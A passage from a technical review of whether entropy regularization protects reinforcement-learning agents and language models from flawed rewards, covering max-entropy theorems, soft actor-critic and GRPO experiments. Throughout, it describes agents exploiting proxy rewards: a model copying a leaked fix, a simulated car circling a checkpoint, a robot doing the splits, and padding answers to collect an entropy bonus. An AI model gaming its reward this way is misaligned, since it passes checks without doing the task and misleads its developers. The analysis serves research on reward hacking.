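Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, unified these results and removed the oddity in the original guarantee. They replaced the entropy bonus with the equivalent penalty on the KL divergence from the uniform policy U, which changes the objective only by a constant, α log n. The adversary may now choose any r′ that satisfies

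E_U[exp((r − r′)/α)] ≤ 1

in every situation. Under any such r′, the policy's average reward is at least E_π[r] − α KL(π‖U).

In the two-action example, the constant is 0.69 and the worst case falls from 2.31 to 1.62. The adversary lowers the better action's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, which leaves the agent indifferent between them. The original reward function now satisfies the condition, and the policy's average reward under it is 1.73, above the guaranteed 1.62.

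The change also reverses a conclusion about α. Eysenbach and Levine had found, to their surprise, that a larger coefficient made the set of covered rewards smaller. With the KL penalty, the set grows with α. However, covering more rewards can lower the value an agent can guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with a reward of 5 for picking up a pill and −1 for stepping into water. The agent with strong regularization could withstand a stronger adversary, but the value it could guarantee was lower. Eysenbach and Levine similarly observe that a policy may have to do nothing to be robust to everything.

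### A floor under the true reward

The adversary's condition leads to a bound for a single choice that a developer could in principle calculate. Let δ(a) be the proxy reward minus the true reward, so that δ is positive where the proxy overrates an action. Define a distribution that favors overrated actions:

q(a) = U(a) exp(δ(a)/α) / E_U[exp(δ/α)].

The KL divergence of π from q can't be negative. Writing it out gives

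KL(π‖U) − E_π[δ]/α + log E_U[exp(δ/α)] ≥ 0,

so the proxy overrates the policy, on average, by at most

E_π[δ] ≤ α KL(π‖U) + α log E_U[exp(δ/α)].

Subtracting this from the average proxy reward gives a floor for the true reward:

E_π[true] ≥ E_π[proxy] − α KL(π‖U) − α log E_U[exp(δ/α)].

The last term, the error term, depends on α and on the errors in the proxy but not on the policy. The two terms before it are, apart from a constant, the objective that entropy regularization maximizes. The Boltzmann policy maximizes this objective, so for a given α it has the highest floor of any policy, whatever the errors are.

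In the thousand-answer example, δ is 2 for the exploit and 0 for the ten honest and 989 useless answers. The floor then works out as follows:

| α | Average proxy | α KL(π‖U) | Error term | Floor | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9995 | 0.6903 | 1.3092 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.9011 | 0.6850 | 0.1738 | 0.042 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 | 0.1638 | 0.1083 | 0.0261 | 0.029 | 0.066 |
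| 1 | 0.0410 | 0.0177 | 0.0064 | 0.017 | 0.027 |

At α = 0.1 the floor is nearly zero. The policy nearly always picks the exploit, so the average proxy reward is almost 2. The penalty for being far from random subtracts 0.69, and the error term subtracts nearly all the rest. The error term is large because exp(2/0.1) is about 485 million, so one exploit among a thousand answers dominates the average. In general, one answer overrated by δ produces a small error term as long as α log n is well above δ. Here the two are equal at α ≈ 0.29, and the error term grows quickly as α falls below that.

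The floor is also poor at high α, because the policy approaches uniformly random choice and the floor approaches the true reward of random choice, which is 0.01. The guarantee becomes nearly exact, but the reward it guarantees is little more than an untrained agent would get.

Between these extremes, the floor reaches at most 0.043, at α ≈ 0.32, where the true reward is 0.131. The gap arises because the bound allows for the worst errors consistent with the error term. For the Boltzmann policy, the bound is exact only if every answer has the same true reward. At α = 0.5, for example, the worst case in Brekelmans and colleagues' set gives all thousand answers a reward of 0.056, lowering the honest answers from 1 and the exploit from 2, and raising the useless answers from 0. Entropy regularization therefore hedges against errors in every high score, although here only the exploit's score is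 wrong.

The floor falls as the number of exploits grows. With 100 exploits, 10 honest answers and 890 useless ones, the error term at α = 0.5 rises from 0.026 to 0.925. The floor is then 0.005, and the actual true reward is 0.012.

### What the theorems leave open

More entropy can raise the floor on the true reward while lowering the true reward itself. In the example with one exploit, increasing α from 0.29 to 0.32 raises the floor from 0.041 to 0.043 but lowers the true reward from 0.137 to 0.131.

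A policy with a high floor can also be much worse than one with a low floor. On the path of steepest ascent from the previous section, the policy that answers honestly 83% of the time has a true reward of 0.83, but its floor at α = 0.5 is −1.13 because it is far from uniform. The bound holds for any policy and any positive α, but no α raises this policy's floor above about −0.31. The Boltzmann policy at α = 0.5 has a floor of 0.029 and a true reward of 0.066. Ranking the two by their floors would therefore favor the Boltzmann policy, which has less than a tenth of the other's true reward.

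The theorems show that maximum-entropy RL is robust to some kinds of reward misspecification, but they don't cover typical exploits. If a proxy overrates an exploit and is right about everything else, no underrated action offsets the exploit, so the average of exp(δ/α) exceeds 1 at every α and the true reward violates Brekelmans and colleagues' condition. A lower bound still holds after subtracting the error term, but a single severe exploit can make that term large enough to cancel the whole guarantee.

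In tasks with many steps, the set can also change during training. Eysenbach and Levine, and Ashlag and colleagues, define the budget as an average over the situations the policy visits, so an error in a situation the policy never reaches uses none of it. The true reward may therefore be inside the set early in training and outside it once the agent has found the exploit.

Ashlag and colleagues add that the adversary behind an action-entropy bonus responds only to the action probabilities in each state, not to how often the agent visits that state. They conclude that action entropy protects mainly against local changes in the reward, and that protection against changes that target the agent's overall pattern of visits requires a state-entropy bonus. The distinction could matter for exploits that take many steps, such as copying a fix from a project's history, where the proxy reward is too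 high for the whole sequence of steps.

Calculating the floor requires the average of exp(δ/α) over random actions, which random checks estimate poorly. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 answers at random, with replacement, and compares their proxy and true rewards. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the exploit. If the sample misses it, the developer would estimate the error term as zero and believe that the floor at α = 0.1 was 1.31, when the true reward is actually 0.0005. Training finds the exploit because, unlike random checks, it searches for high scores. Checking answers from the trained policy would reveal the exploit almost immediately, but it would also measure the true reward directly, which makes the floor unnecessary. For some heavy-tailed error distributions, the average is infinite at every α, a problem that a later section discusses for language models.

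The experimental support for the reward theorem is also limited. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks, then scored them under the worst-case reward. Agents trained with and without the entropy bonus did well on the ordinary reward, but only those trained with it did well on the worst-case reward. The worst-case reward is r(s,a) − log π(a|s), which averages to the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. This is essentially the same quantity that soft actor-critic trains agents to maximize, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show what happens when a reward is exploitable.

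### The case for the guarantee

Eysenbach and Levine argue that developers who already use maximum-entropy RL for other reasons get the worst-case guarantee with no extra work. Other methods for robust RL often train a second agent as the adversary or solve an additional optimization problem at each update, which adds settings to tune. When Eysenbach and Levine changed the masses of simulated robots, they found that soft actor-critic with a large entropy coefficient was at least competitive with two purpose-built methods. They don't claim that it is the best robust method, and they acknowledge that someone still has to choose the coefficient.

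The agent needs no model of the reward's errors during training, but this also limits what the theorems can offer. They reinterpret an objective that developers were already using, so proving them doesn't change how an agent trained on that objective behaves. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a longer version of Derman and colleagues' paper, remarks that some earlier work on this duality justified regularization without contributing a new algorithm.

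The case for entropy regularization is strongest when the proxy's errors are small and spread across many answers. Suppose the proxy overrates half of the thousand answers by 0.1 and underrates the other half by 0.1. The error term is then 0.01 at α = 0.5 and 0.043 at α = 0.1. The single exploit produces an error term of 1.31 at α = 0.1, about thirty times as large, although its average absolute error across all answers is only 0.002, compared with 0.1 in the diffuse case. Noise in a learned reward model may resemble the diffuse case, where the guarantee remains useful even at low entropy.

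However, an agent doesn't need an entropy bonus to be safe from errors this small. If the proxy never overrates an answer by more than 0.1, any policy's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus 0.1. In this example, a deterministic agent that always picked the top-scoring answer would get a true reward of at least 1.9. The entropy bound for the Boltzmann policy at α = 0.1 guarantees only 1.27.

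The reason is that as α approaches zero, the error term approaches the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any answer, and as α grows, it approaches the average error over all answers. Ashlag and colleagues prove the corresponding limits for state entropy and expect them to hold for action entropy too. Low entropy therefore suits a developer who can bound the worst error, and high entropy suits one who can bound only the average. In an exploit, the worst error is large and the average is tiny, so high entropy protects against it better, but it also produces the mostly useless behavior in the thousand-answer example.

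A developer who can list several candidate rewards has a better option. Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for any set of candidates, there is a training reward whose maximum-entropy policy achieves the highest possible worst-case reward across the set. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find that training reward, because it constructs the reward from the policy the developer is looking for. They also propose an approximate method that searches for a training reward whose robust set contains all the candidates. They tested it on ten small problems, each with five actions and five random candidate rewards. On average, it achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for a uniformly random policy and 56% for a policy that maximized the lowest candidate reward for each action.

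For the thousand-answer question, suppose the developer suspects that the exploit might be worthless and treats both the proxy and the true reward as candidates. The policy with the best worst case then answers honestly every time and earns 1 under either reward. Training on the proxy with an entropy bonus never raises the share of honest answers above 13.7%. The difference comes entirely from knowing which answer to suspect, which the entropy bonus can't provide.

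## How does soft actor-critic behave when its reward is wrong?

The guarantees in the previous section concern the maximum-entropy objective. Soft actor-critic (SAC) optimizes that objective with neural networks and several approximations, some of which change how much probability the policy assigns to an exploit. The entropy bonus can also become a flaw in the reward, because an agent may neglect its task to collect more of the bonus.

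### How the algorithm works

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version of soft actor-critic, which trains an actor and two critics together. The actor is the policy. For each situation, it outputs a bell curve over actions, such as how hard to drive each motor of a robot. Each critic estimates Q(s,a), the future reward and entropy bonus the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s.

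The agent stores every step in a replay buffer, recording the situation, the action, the proxy reward and the next situation. Each training update draws a random batch of stored steps, so the algorithm can learn from the same step many times. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used a buffer of a million steps and batches of 256. An exploit that the agent happens to find early can therefore influence training long afterwards.

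In each update, both critics move toward the value

y = r + γ [ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ],

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is a new action drawn from the current policy. Slowly changing copies of the critics supply the Q values on the right, which stabilizes training. The term −α log π(a′|s′) averages to α times the policy's entropy in s′, so the critics count future randomness as part of the return. If the episode ends at this step, the whole bracket is zero.

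SAC uses the smaller of its two critics' value estimates because a policy trained to maximize value tends to find actions that a critic overestimates. The second critic gives no protection against a flawed reward, because both critics learn from the same proxy and will assign high values to an exploit.

The actor update then reduces the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a). Apart from a constant, this average is α times the KL divergence of the policy from the Boltzmann policy, which is proportional to exp(Q/α). Each update therefore moves the actor toward the Boltzmann policy, but the actor's bell curve has only one peak and often can't match it.

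Suppose the Boltzmann policy has two narrow, bell-shaped peaks far apart, with 60% of the probability on an exploit and 40% on honest behavior. A bell curve that matches the exploit's peak has a divergence from the Boltzmann policy of log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats, and one that matches the honest peak has a divergence of 0.92 nats. A curve wide enough to cover both would have a higher divergence, because it would put much of its probability on the bad actions in between. The best bell-shaped policy therefore chooses the exploit almost every time, whereas an exact Boltzmann policy would choose it 60% of the time. Haarnoja and colleagues mention that more flexible policies can represent several peaks.

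During testing, the trained agents also took the mean action instead of sampling one at random. An agent tested this way gets no protection from acting at random, although training with entropy regularization may still have changed its mean action.

### Setting a target for entropy

The right value of α depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the agent improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the developer choose a minimum average entropy, H̄, and adjust α automatically by reducing

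J(α) = α (H(π) − H̄).

Automatic temperature tuning raises the temperature α when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes α as a Lagrange multiplier in a constrained optimization problem. It measures how much reward the agent gives up to meet the target.

The usual target entropy is −1 nat for each dimension of the action. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because a uniform distribution over a range of width w has entropy log w, which is negative when w is less than 1. If each motor accepts values from −1 to 1, choosing uniformly from the full range gives 0.69 nats per motor. A policy that chooses uniformly from 18% of that range has −1 nat per motor and meets the target.

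In a single decision, an entropy target can limit an exploit better than a fixed coefficient. In the thousand-answer example with α fixed at 0.3, the exploit gets 38% of the probability if its proxy reward is 2, and 99.8% if it is 4. The policy's entropy in the first case is 4.6 nats. A policy held to that entropy can't choose any one answer more than about 43% of the time, however high the answer's proxy reward. The remaining probability could still go mostly to useless answers.

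This limit is much weaker in tasks with many steps, because the entropy target applies to the average over situations. Haarnoja and colleagues chose an average so that the policy could explore where the best action is unclear and act almost deterministically where it is clear. If an exploit depends on a few precise actions, the agent can take them reliably and make up the entropy elsewhere.

An agent may be able to meet its entropy target while still exploiting a flawed reward. Suppose a simulated car earns a point each time it passes a checkpoint, and circling one checkpoint earns more than finishing the course. The car has two controls, steering and throttle, so the usual entropy target is −2 nats. If it can keep circling while both controls vary over 18% of their range, it meets the target without losing any reward. The entropy weight α then falls toward zero, and training becomes ordinary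 maximization of the flawed reward, so the car keeps circling with slight variations from lap to lap and never finishes the course.

*Mind Your Entropy* (2025) proposes constraining the entropy of the whole trajectory instead of the entropy in each situation. This may not break the loop either. In a deterministic simulator, trajectory entropy is the sum of the action entropies along the way, so a car that wobbles around the checkpoint has high trajectory entropy. Some versions of SAC, such as the one in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), also lower the entropy target during training, so any protection from entropy would weaken as the agent becomes more skilled.

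### Training on altered rewards

Husain and colleagues, whose duality theorem appears in the previous section, also tested SAC by training agents on altered rewards with different entropy coefficients. They scored the resulting policies on the true reward over 1,000 episodes.

In the first task, Pendulum-v0, a weak motor has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The true reward is at most zero and falls roughly with the square of the angle from upright, so a pendulum hanging straight down scores about −9.9 per step. Whenever the true reward was −5 or lower, Husain and colleagues added a random bonus with a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.1. Hanging down then scored about −4.9, and balancing upright still scored 0.

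The second task, HalfCheetah-v2, rewards a simulated two-legged runner for moving forward. The altered reward added a random bonus, with a mean of 3 and the same variance as before, whenever the true reward was zero or lower. Standing still, which has a true reward of about 0, therefore earned an average of about 3 points per step.

In both tasks, agents trained with some entropy earned more true reward than agents trained with none. But the true reward fell when the entropy coefficient was too high, at 1 in Pendulum and 2.5 in HalfCheetah. Husain and colleagues plot these results but don't state the size of the effect.

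The bonuses stop abruptly at a threshold, and an agent that explores little could get stuck on the wrong side of it in either task. This explanation is simpler than the idea that a moderate amount of entropy protects against a flawed reward, though the result fits both. A pendulum position with a true reward of −5.1 scores about −0.1 on the altered reward, almost as much as balancing upright. A slightly better position, with a true reward of −4.9, gets no bonus and scores −4.9. As the pendulum swings upward past the threshold, the agent's reward therefore drops by about 5 points. Similarly, a slow walk by the cheetah with a true reward of 1 earns less than standing still.

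Beyond the barrier, the same behavior is best under both the altered and the true reward. Husain and colleagues point out that the altered reward in Pendulum is still highest when the pendulum is upright. A well-trained cheetah typically earns about 10 points per step, far more than the 3 for standing still. An agent that fully maximized either altered reward would therefore do well on the true reward. In the thousand-answer example, by contrast, fully maximizing the proxy leads to the exploit.

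Entropy may have helped by making the agents explore past the barrier, as it can with a correct reward. Husain and colleagues don't report how the same coefficients performed on the unaltered rewards, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. A stricter test would make an exploit the best behavior under the proxy, for example by giving the cheetah 20 points per step for standing still. An agent without an entropy bonus should learn to stand still, and the true reward would show whether adding the bonus made the cheetah run or only twitch in place.

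### Changed environments and changed rewards

Eysenbach and Levine ran more simulations, but in most of them they changed the environment, not the reward. In one, they trained two agents to push a puck to a goal with a robot arm, using the same code but an entropy coefficient of 0.01 for one and 0.00001 for the other. They then placed an obstacle in the way. The agent with almost no entropy bonus always took the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle. The other agent had learned many routes and often got around it. Entropy also helped when they moved a button that a robot had to press.

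Another task was to insert a peg into a hole. Eysenbach and Levine searched for the worst direction to move the hole. With small shifts, agents trained with and without entropy both succeeded almost every time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimeters, only the agent trained with entropy still succeeded, and with larger shifts both failed.

The goals in these tasks stayed correct, so every alternative route led to something the designers wanted. If the reward had favored an exploit, training with entropy could have taught the agent several routes to the exploit, and blocking one might not have stopped the agent from reaching it.

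This randomness can be selective. In one navigation task, the agent had to cross a square area without entering zones that carried a large penalty. Its policy had low entropy near those zones and higher entropy later, when random movement was safe. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary policy helped it get around a new obstacle but also sent it into the penalty zones. Selective randomness would let an agent carry out the delicate steps of an exploit precisely and act randomly elsewhere.

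Only one of the larger simulations, the worst-case test from the previous section, changed the reward. That test scored SAC on almost the same quantity that SAC maximizes, so it gives no evidence about how SAC behaves when the reward favors an exploit.

### The entropy bonus as a misspecified reward

Designers usually want the agent to do the task and don't value randomness for its own sake. The reward plus the entropy bonus is therefore a proxy for what they want, and an agent can exploit the bonus even when the task reward is correct.

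Suppose an agent can end an episode by reaching a goal worth 10 points, or wander around and gain one nat of entropy per step. With α = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever is worth

0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20,

twice as much as the goal. Even if the agent stands next to the goal, waiting one more step costs it 0.1 points through discounting and earns 0.2 in entropy, so it always gains by waiting. The goal becomes the better choice only when α is below 0.1. A time limit on training episodes doesn't solve the problem, because developers usually have the critics estimate value as if the episode continued past the limit.

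Negative entropy can give an agent a reason to end an episode early. A robot with four motors has an entropy of −4 nats per step at the usual target. At α = 0.2, it loses 0.8 points per step, so it can gain by falling over if that ends the episode.

Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation. Their walking robot could earn 300 points by walking to the end of the course and lost 100 if it fell, but it did the splits to collect the entropy bonus. It began doing this after about a million training steps, by which time most episodes were lasting until the 1,600-step limit. By about 1.2 million steps, automatic tuning had lowered α and made the bonus too small to be an incentive, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million.

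They also returned to their five-position chain, where SAC had barely learned with α fixed at 0.2. With automatic tuning, SAC eventually reached the end of the chain every time, but it learned more slowly than two modified versions of the algorithm:

- SACLite removes the entropy term from the critics' target but keeps it in the actor's update.
- SACZero keeps the entropy term in the critics' target but subtracts its running average, so the bonus averages about zero.

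With either change, endless wandering in the example above would be worth about 0 instead of 20.

Yu and colleagues compared the three versions on many simulated tasks. On four standard running and hopping tasks, the versions performed nearly the same, except that SACZero beat SAC on HalfCheetah. On eight tasks from another benchmark, SACLite did much better than SAC on three and about as well on the other five.

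The entropy bonus can also hurt SAC when an agent can't gain entropy by prolonging the episode. On four robot-arm tasks with no natural end, SAC did much worse than SACLite at two, pushing a box and picking one up. Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The average bonus changes as α adjusts, so the critics' targets keep shifting, and the bonus may also favor behavior that doesn't serve the task. Subtracting the average, as SACZero does, should fix only the first problem. SACZero matched SACLite at pushing but was clearly worse at sliding a puck and picking up the box, so both problems seem to contribute.

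The entropy bonus also conflicted with safety. In six navigation tasks, an agent had to reach goals while violating a safety constraint at most once every 2,000 steps on average. In the two tasks that involved pushing an object, SAC still exceeded this limit after 5 million training steps. SACLite and SACZero met it in all six tasks.

Removing entropy from the return didn't seem to make agents more fragile. Yu and colleagues added an obstacle to a navigation task like Eysenbach and Levine's. SAC scored 9.46, and SACLite, which leaves entropy out of the return, scored 9.68. The highest possible score without the obstacle was about 10.3. SACLite also did well on the worst-case reward that Eysenbach and Levine used.

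These results suggest that a developer who wants a random policy should put the entropy term only in the actor's update. Yu and colleagues don't argue that maximum-entropy RL is unnecessary, and they didn't train agents on flawed task rewards. Their two fixes stop agents from exploiting the entropy bonus, but a flaw in the task reward would remain in the critics' target, so agents could still exploit it.

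### Tasks that need precise control

Zhang and colleagues found that entropy can also mislead an agent when only a narrow range of actions is safe. In their two-step example, described in an earlier section, SAC chose a worse situation because it could act more randomly there. They looked for the same effect in six control tasks by comparing SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus.

SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast car along a path, flying a four-rotor drone and walking with a four-legged robot. It did much better than PPO on the other three tasks, which were balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping on one leg. On the drone task, SAC learned quickly when a simplified simulator let it control only thrust and pitch, but it failed when it had to control all four rotors independently.

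To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of critics on the same data without the entropy term. At a moment when the car was about to drift far off its path, these critics gave high values only to the small range of actions that would save it, braking and steering back. The critics with the entropy term gave high values to a broad range of actions that took the car further off course, because the entropy term rewarded how random the policy would be in the situations that followed. SAC drove on and left the path, while PPO braked and steered back.

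They then modified SAC to compare the two sets of critics in each situation and drop the entropy term wherever the two sets differed greatly. The table gives average returns (higher is better) with standard deviations.

| Version of SAC | Car | Drone | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Automatically tuned α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
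| Entropy ignored where critics disagree | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The modified version had the best average on the car and drone tasks, where SAC had struggled, and stayed close to the original on the hopping task. The gain was clearest on the drone, while the differences on the car were no larger than the variation between runs. Automatic tuning improved the average for the car but lowered it for the drone and the hopping robot, perhaps because it applies one coefficient to every situation. Zhang and colleagues present their modification only as a test of their explanation, because comparing the critics reliably would be impractical with many action dimensions.

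The wall task shows how the same distortion can help. The agent earns 500 points for reaching a goal behind a wall, loses 200 for hitting the wall and gets small rewards for moving closer to the goal. PPO moved toward the goal, stopped in front of the wall and gradually became less random, which made it even less likely to find a way around. SAC kept exploring and found a way around. The reward was correct in this task, so the benefit came from escaping a local optimum. The altered rewards in Husain and colleagues' experiment created similar local optima, so better exploration is a plausible explanation for their result too.

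## How do entropy bonuses work in language model training?

Most developers train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant, and few use soft actor-critic. GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same question instead of using a critic. If developers add an entropy bonus, they usually add it to the loss, not the reward.

### One step of GRPO

For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and a checker gives each answer a reward Rᵢ. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define the advantage of an answer as

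Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the checker accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the accepted answers more likely and those of the rejected answers less likely. If the checker accepts all eight or none, the model learns nothing from that question.

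GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If one of the two accepted answers copied a leaked fix, GRPO reinforces the commands used to find that fix as strongly as it reinforces the genuine repair in the other answer.

Developers often make several updates on one batch of answers, so the policy being updated drifts away from the one that wrote them. For each token, let w be its current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. GRPO maximizes the average over tokens of

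min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where the clip function keeps w within the stated range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token from an accepted answer that started at 1% gets no further push once it reaches 1.2%.

### Where the bonus enters

The usual entropy bonus adds α·H̄ to this objective, where H̄ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over all positions in the sampled answers. The coefficient α is small. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses 0.001 for its comparison runs, and *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) uses 0.002 in one of two settings.

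The reward term easily outweighs a bonus of this size. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, and the likely token appears in an answer with an advantage of 1. The reward term raises that token's logit by 0.01 times the step size. At α = 0.001, the bonus lowers it by about 0.000046 times the step size, an effect about 220 times smaller. The bonus matters mainly when the token is about equally common in accepted and rejected answers, because the increases and decreases from the reward term then cancel.

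Entropy can instead be part of the reward, as in the maximum-entropy objective that Shen analyzes. The gradient then also credits each token with the entropy of all the tokens after it, so phrases become more likely when they lead into text the model is uncertain about.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposes a third version, which adds an entropy term to the advantage but treats it as a fixed number when computing the gradient. The term gives more credit to tokens chosen at uncertain positions without directly pushing the distribution toward randomness. A cap stops it from turning a negative advantage positive. But if the checker has accepted an exploit, the advantage is already positive, and the term further reinforces the exploit's uncertain tokens.

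### Why entropy collapses

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall of policy entropy toward zero during training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found it consistently in runs that did nothing to prevent it. They explain it with a covariance. If a small update changes each token's logit by η times its advantage, then

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a)).

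Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. Reinforcing a likely token or penalizing a rare one concentrates the distribution, while reinforcing a rare token or penalizing a likely one spreads it out. A pretrained model is often right where it is confident, so the covariance between token likelihood and advantage stays mostly positive and entropy keeps falling.

According to Wang and colleagues, raising the logit of a single token with probability p lowers entropy if p is greater than e^(−H), where H is the current entropy in nats, and raises it if p is smaller. For three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the entropy is 1.03 nats and the threshold is 36%, so rewarding the first token lowers entropy and rewarding either of the others raises it. In a full GRPO step, the threshold shifts because the update changes all the logits at once.

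As entropy falls, the answers in a group become more alike and tend to earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. The final answers can also become less varied. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, compared a math model trained on worked solutions with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. They sampled 640 attempts at each of 60 problems. The further-trained model gave much less varied answers, and it was no more likely to solve a problem within many attempts.

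Cui and colleagues also fitted a simple curve to the relation between entropy and performance:

R = b − a·e^H,

where R is the score on test problems and a and b are constants for each model. At zero entropy the score reaches its predicted ceiling, b − a. The experiments covered eleven models from four families. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. A curve fitted to the first 36 updates predicted the next 200 with an error of about 1%, as Cui and colleagues report.

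This relation may not hold everywhere, so keeping entropy high may not always lower performance. These runs had no entropy control, so entropy and training time changed together. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same curve only under special assumptions, including a particular learning-rate schedule.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) adjusted the bonus to hold entropy near its starting value. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, still kept rising and passed that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average score ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on a test of following instructions, so a developer can't infer performance from entropy alone.

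The covariance formula has held up better than the fitted curve. Yu and colleagues compared 44 pairs of successive saved models from 11 runs, and the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them. Its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a more exact version. Because tokens share parameters, reinforcing one token also changes the probabilities of others, and this version accounts for that. They also found that entropy throughout training predicts test accuracy better than final entropy does, and that runs that differed only in their last steps performed about equally well.

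Entropy can also rise. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of agent training, proves that this happens when there is a negative covariance between a response's log-probability and the rate at which training changes that log-probability. None of these formulas contains the true reward, so reinforcing a likely exploit lowers entropy just as reinforcing a likely honest answer does.

### Why a fixed bonus is hard to set

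In Shen's analysis, an entropy term can cost the policy reward even after training has converged. The bound on this cost is

α (L log V − log N),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, L is the maximum length of an answer and N is the number of optimal answers. This is the α log n effect from the thousand-answer example, with every possible string of tokens counted as an action. With 100,000 tokens, answers of up to 3,072 tokens and α = 0.002, the first term is about 71, while a correct answer earns at most 1. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ different answers were optimal, the second term would subtract only 0.46.

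This is a worst-case bound, and real training stays far from it, because a pretrained model starts with almost no probability on gibberish. The push toward uniform choice is still a problem. In robotics or games it makes a policy try a modest number of alternatives, but in text it mostly favors wrong tokens, because nearly all of the vocabulary is wrong at most positions.

A fixed coefficient also doesn't adjust as the pressure toward collapse changes during training. In one of Shen's runs with a constant bonus, entropy was stable at first but began to swing widely after about step 200, and performance stopped improving.

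Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes similar trouble with a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model. In the first version, which had no bonus, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats in 250 steps. Versions two and three added a fixed bonus, but entropy still collapsed when the coefficient was small, and the agent produced incoherent noise when it was large. Verma concludes that a global bonus has no stable setting.

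That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with fixed coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002. Both reduced the collapse, and the larger one reduced it more. They also reduced overconfidence, which in these runs meant assigning high probability to wrong answers as well as right ones. Verma's account covers only one agent, and its accuracy figures are unreliable because two headline scores fell by about 7 and 11 points when Verma re-measured them on 500 questions per dataset. But the entropy measurements don't depend on those tests, and they show the same pattern as Shen's.

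Even a stable bonus may achieve little. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the original GRPO work and several later studies found minimal or ambiguous benefits from standard bonuses. One possible reason, given in *PAEC* (2026), is that a global bonus doesn't determine where in an answer the extra entropy should go.

### A clamped, self-adjusting bonus

Shen's proposed remedy, AEnt, changes the entropy bonus in two ways. First, it calculates entropy over only the more likely tokens at each position, dropping the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Second, it adjusts the bonus's coefficient automatically, much as soft actor-critic does, to keep this clamped entropy between two limits. In one setting the limits were 0.13 and 0.24 nats.

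Shen trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives the average score across the six, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 50.3 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 |
| GRPO with a fixed bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 |
| AEnt | 46.8 | 64.4 |

AEnt scored about 2 points higher than the fixed bonus, which added less than 1 point to GRPO. Both gains are small, and Shen chose each method's best saved model by its score on the same benchmarks, which inflates all the figures. In a separate test, AEnt with a constant coefficient scored about as well as the self-adjusting version, so the clamping probably accounts for most of the gain. Adjusting the coefficient kept entropy steady and answers shorter.

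The thousand-answer example suggests that, when the reward is flawed, clamping could raise the honest share without removing the exploit. Suppose the bonus ignored 900 of the 989 useless answers, and the policy gave them almost no probability. The highest honest share that any α could achieve would rise from 13.7% to about 35%, but the exploit would still get 33% at that point. An exploit is usually fluent text made of likely tokens, so clamping would keep gibberish from taking up probability but leave the exploit in place. Shen's experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers and didn't test clamping with a flawed reward.

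### How a model can game the bonus

A policy can exploit the entropy bonus itself, as the simulated robot that did the splits showed. The simplest way for a language model to do this is to write longer answers. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 point, and every answer also gets a bonus of α times its total entropy. If α = 0.002 and the model averages 0.3 nats per token, the bonus is 0.6 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 1.8 for one of 3,000. A wrong answer of 3,000 tokens then gets a higher total reward (1.8) than a correct answer of 1,000 tokens (1.6).

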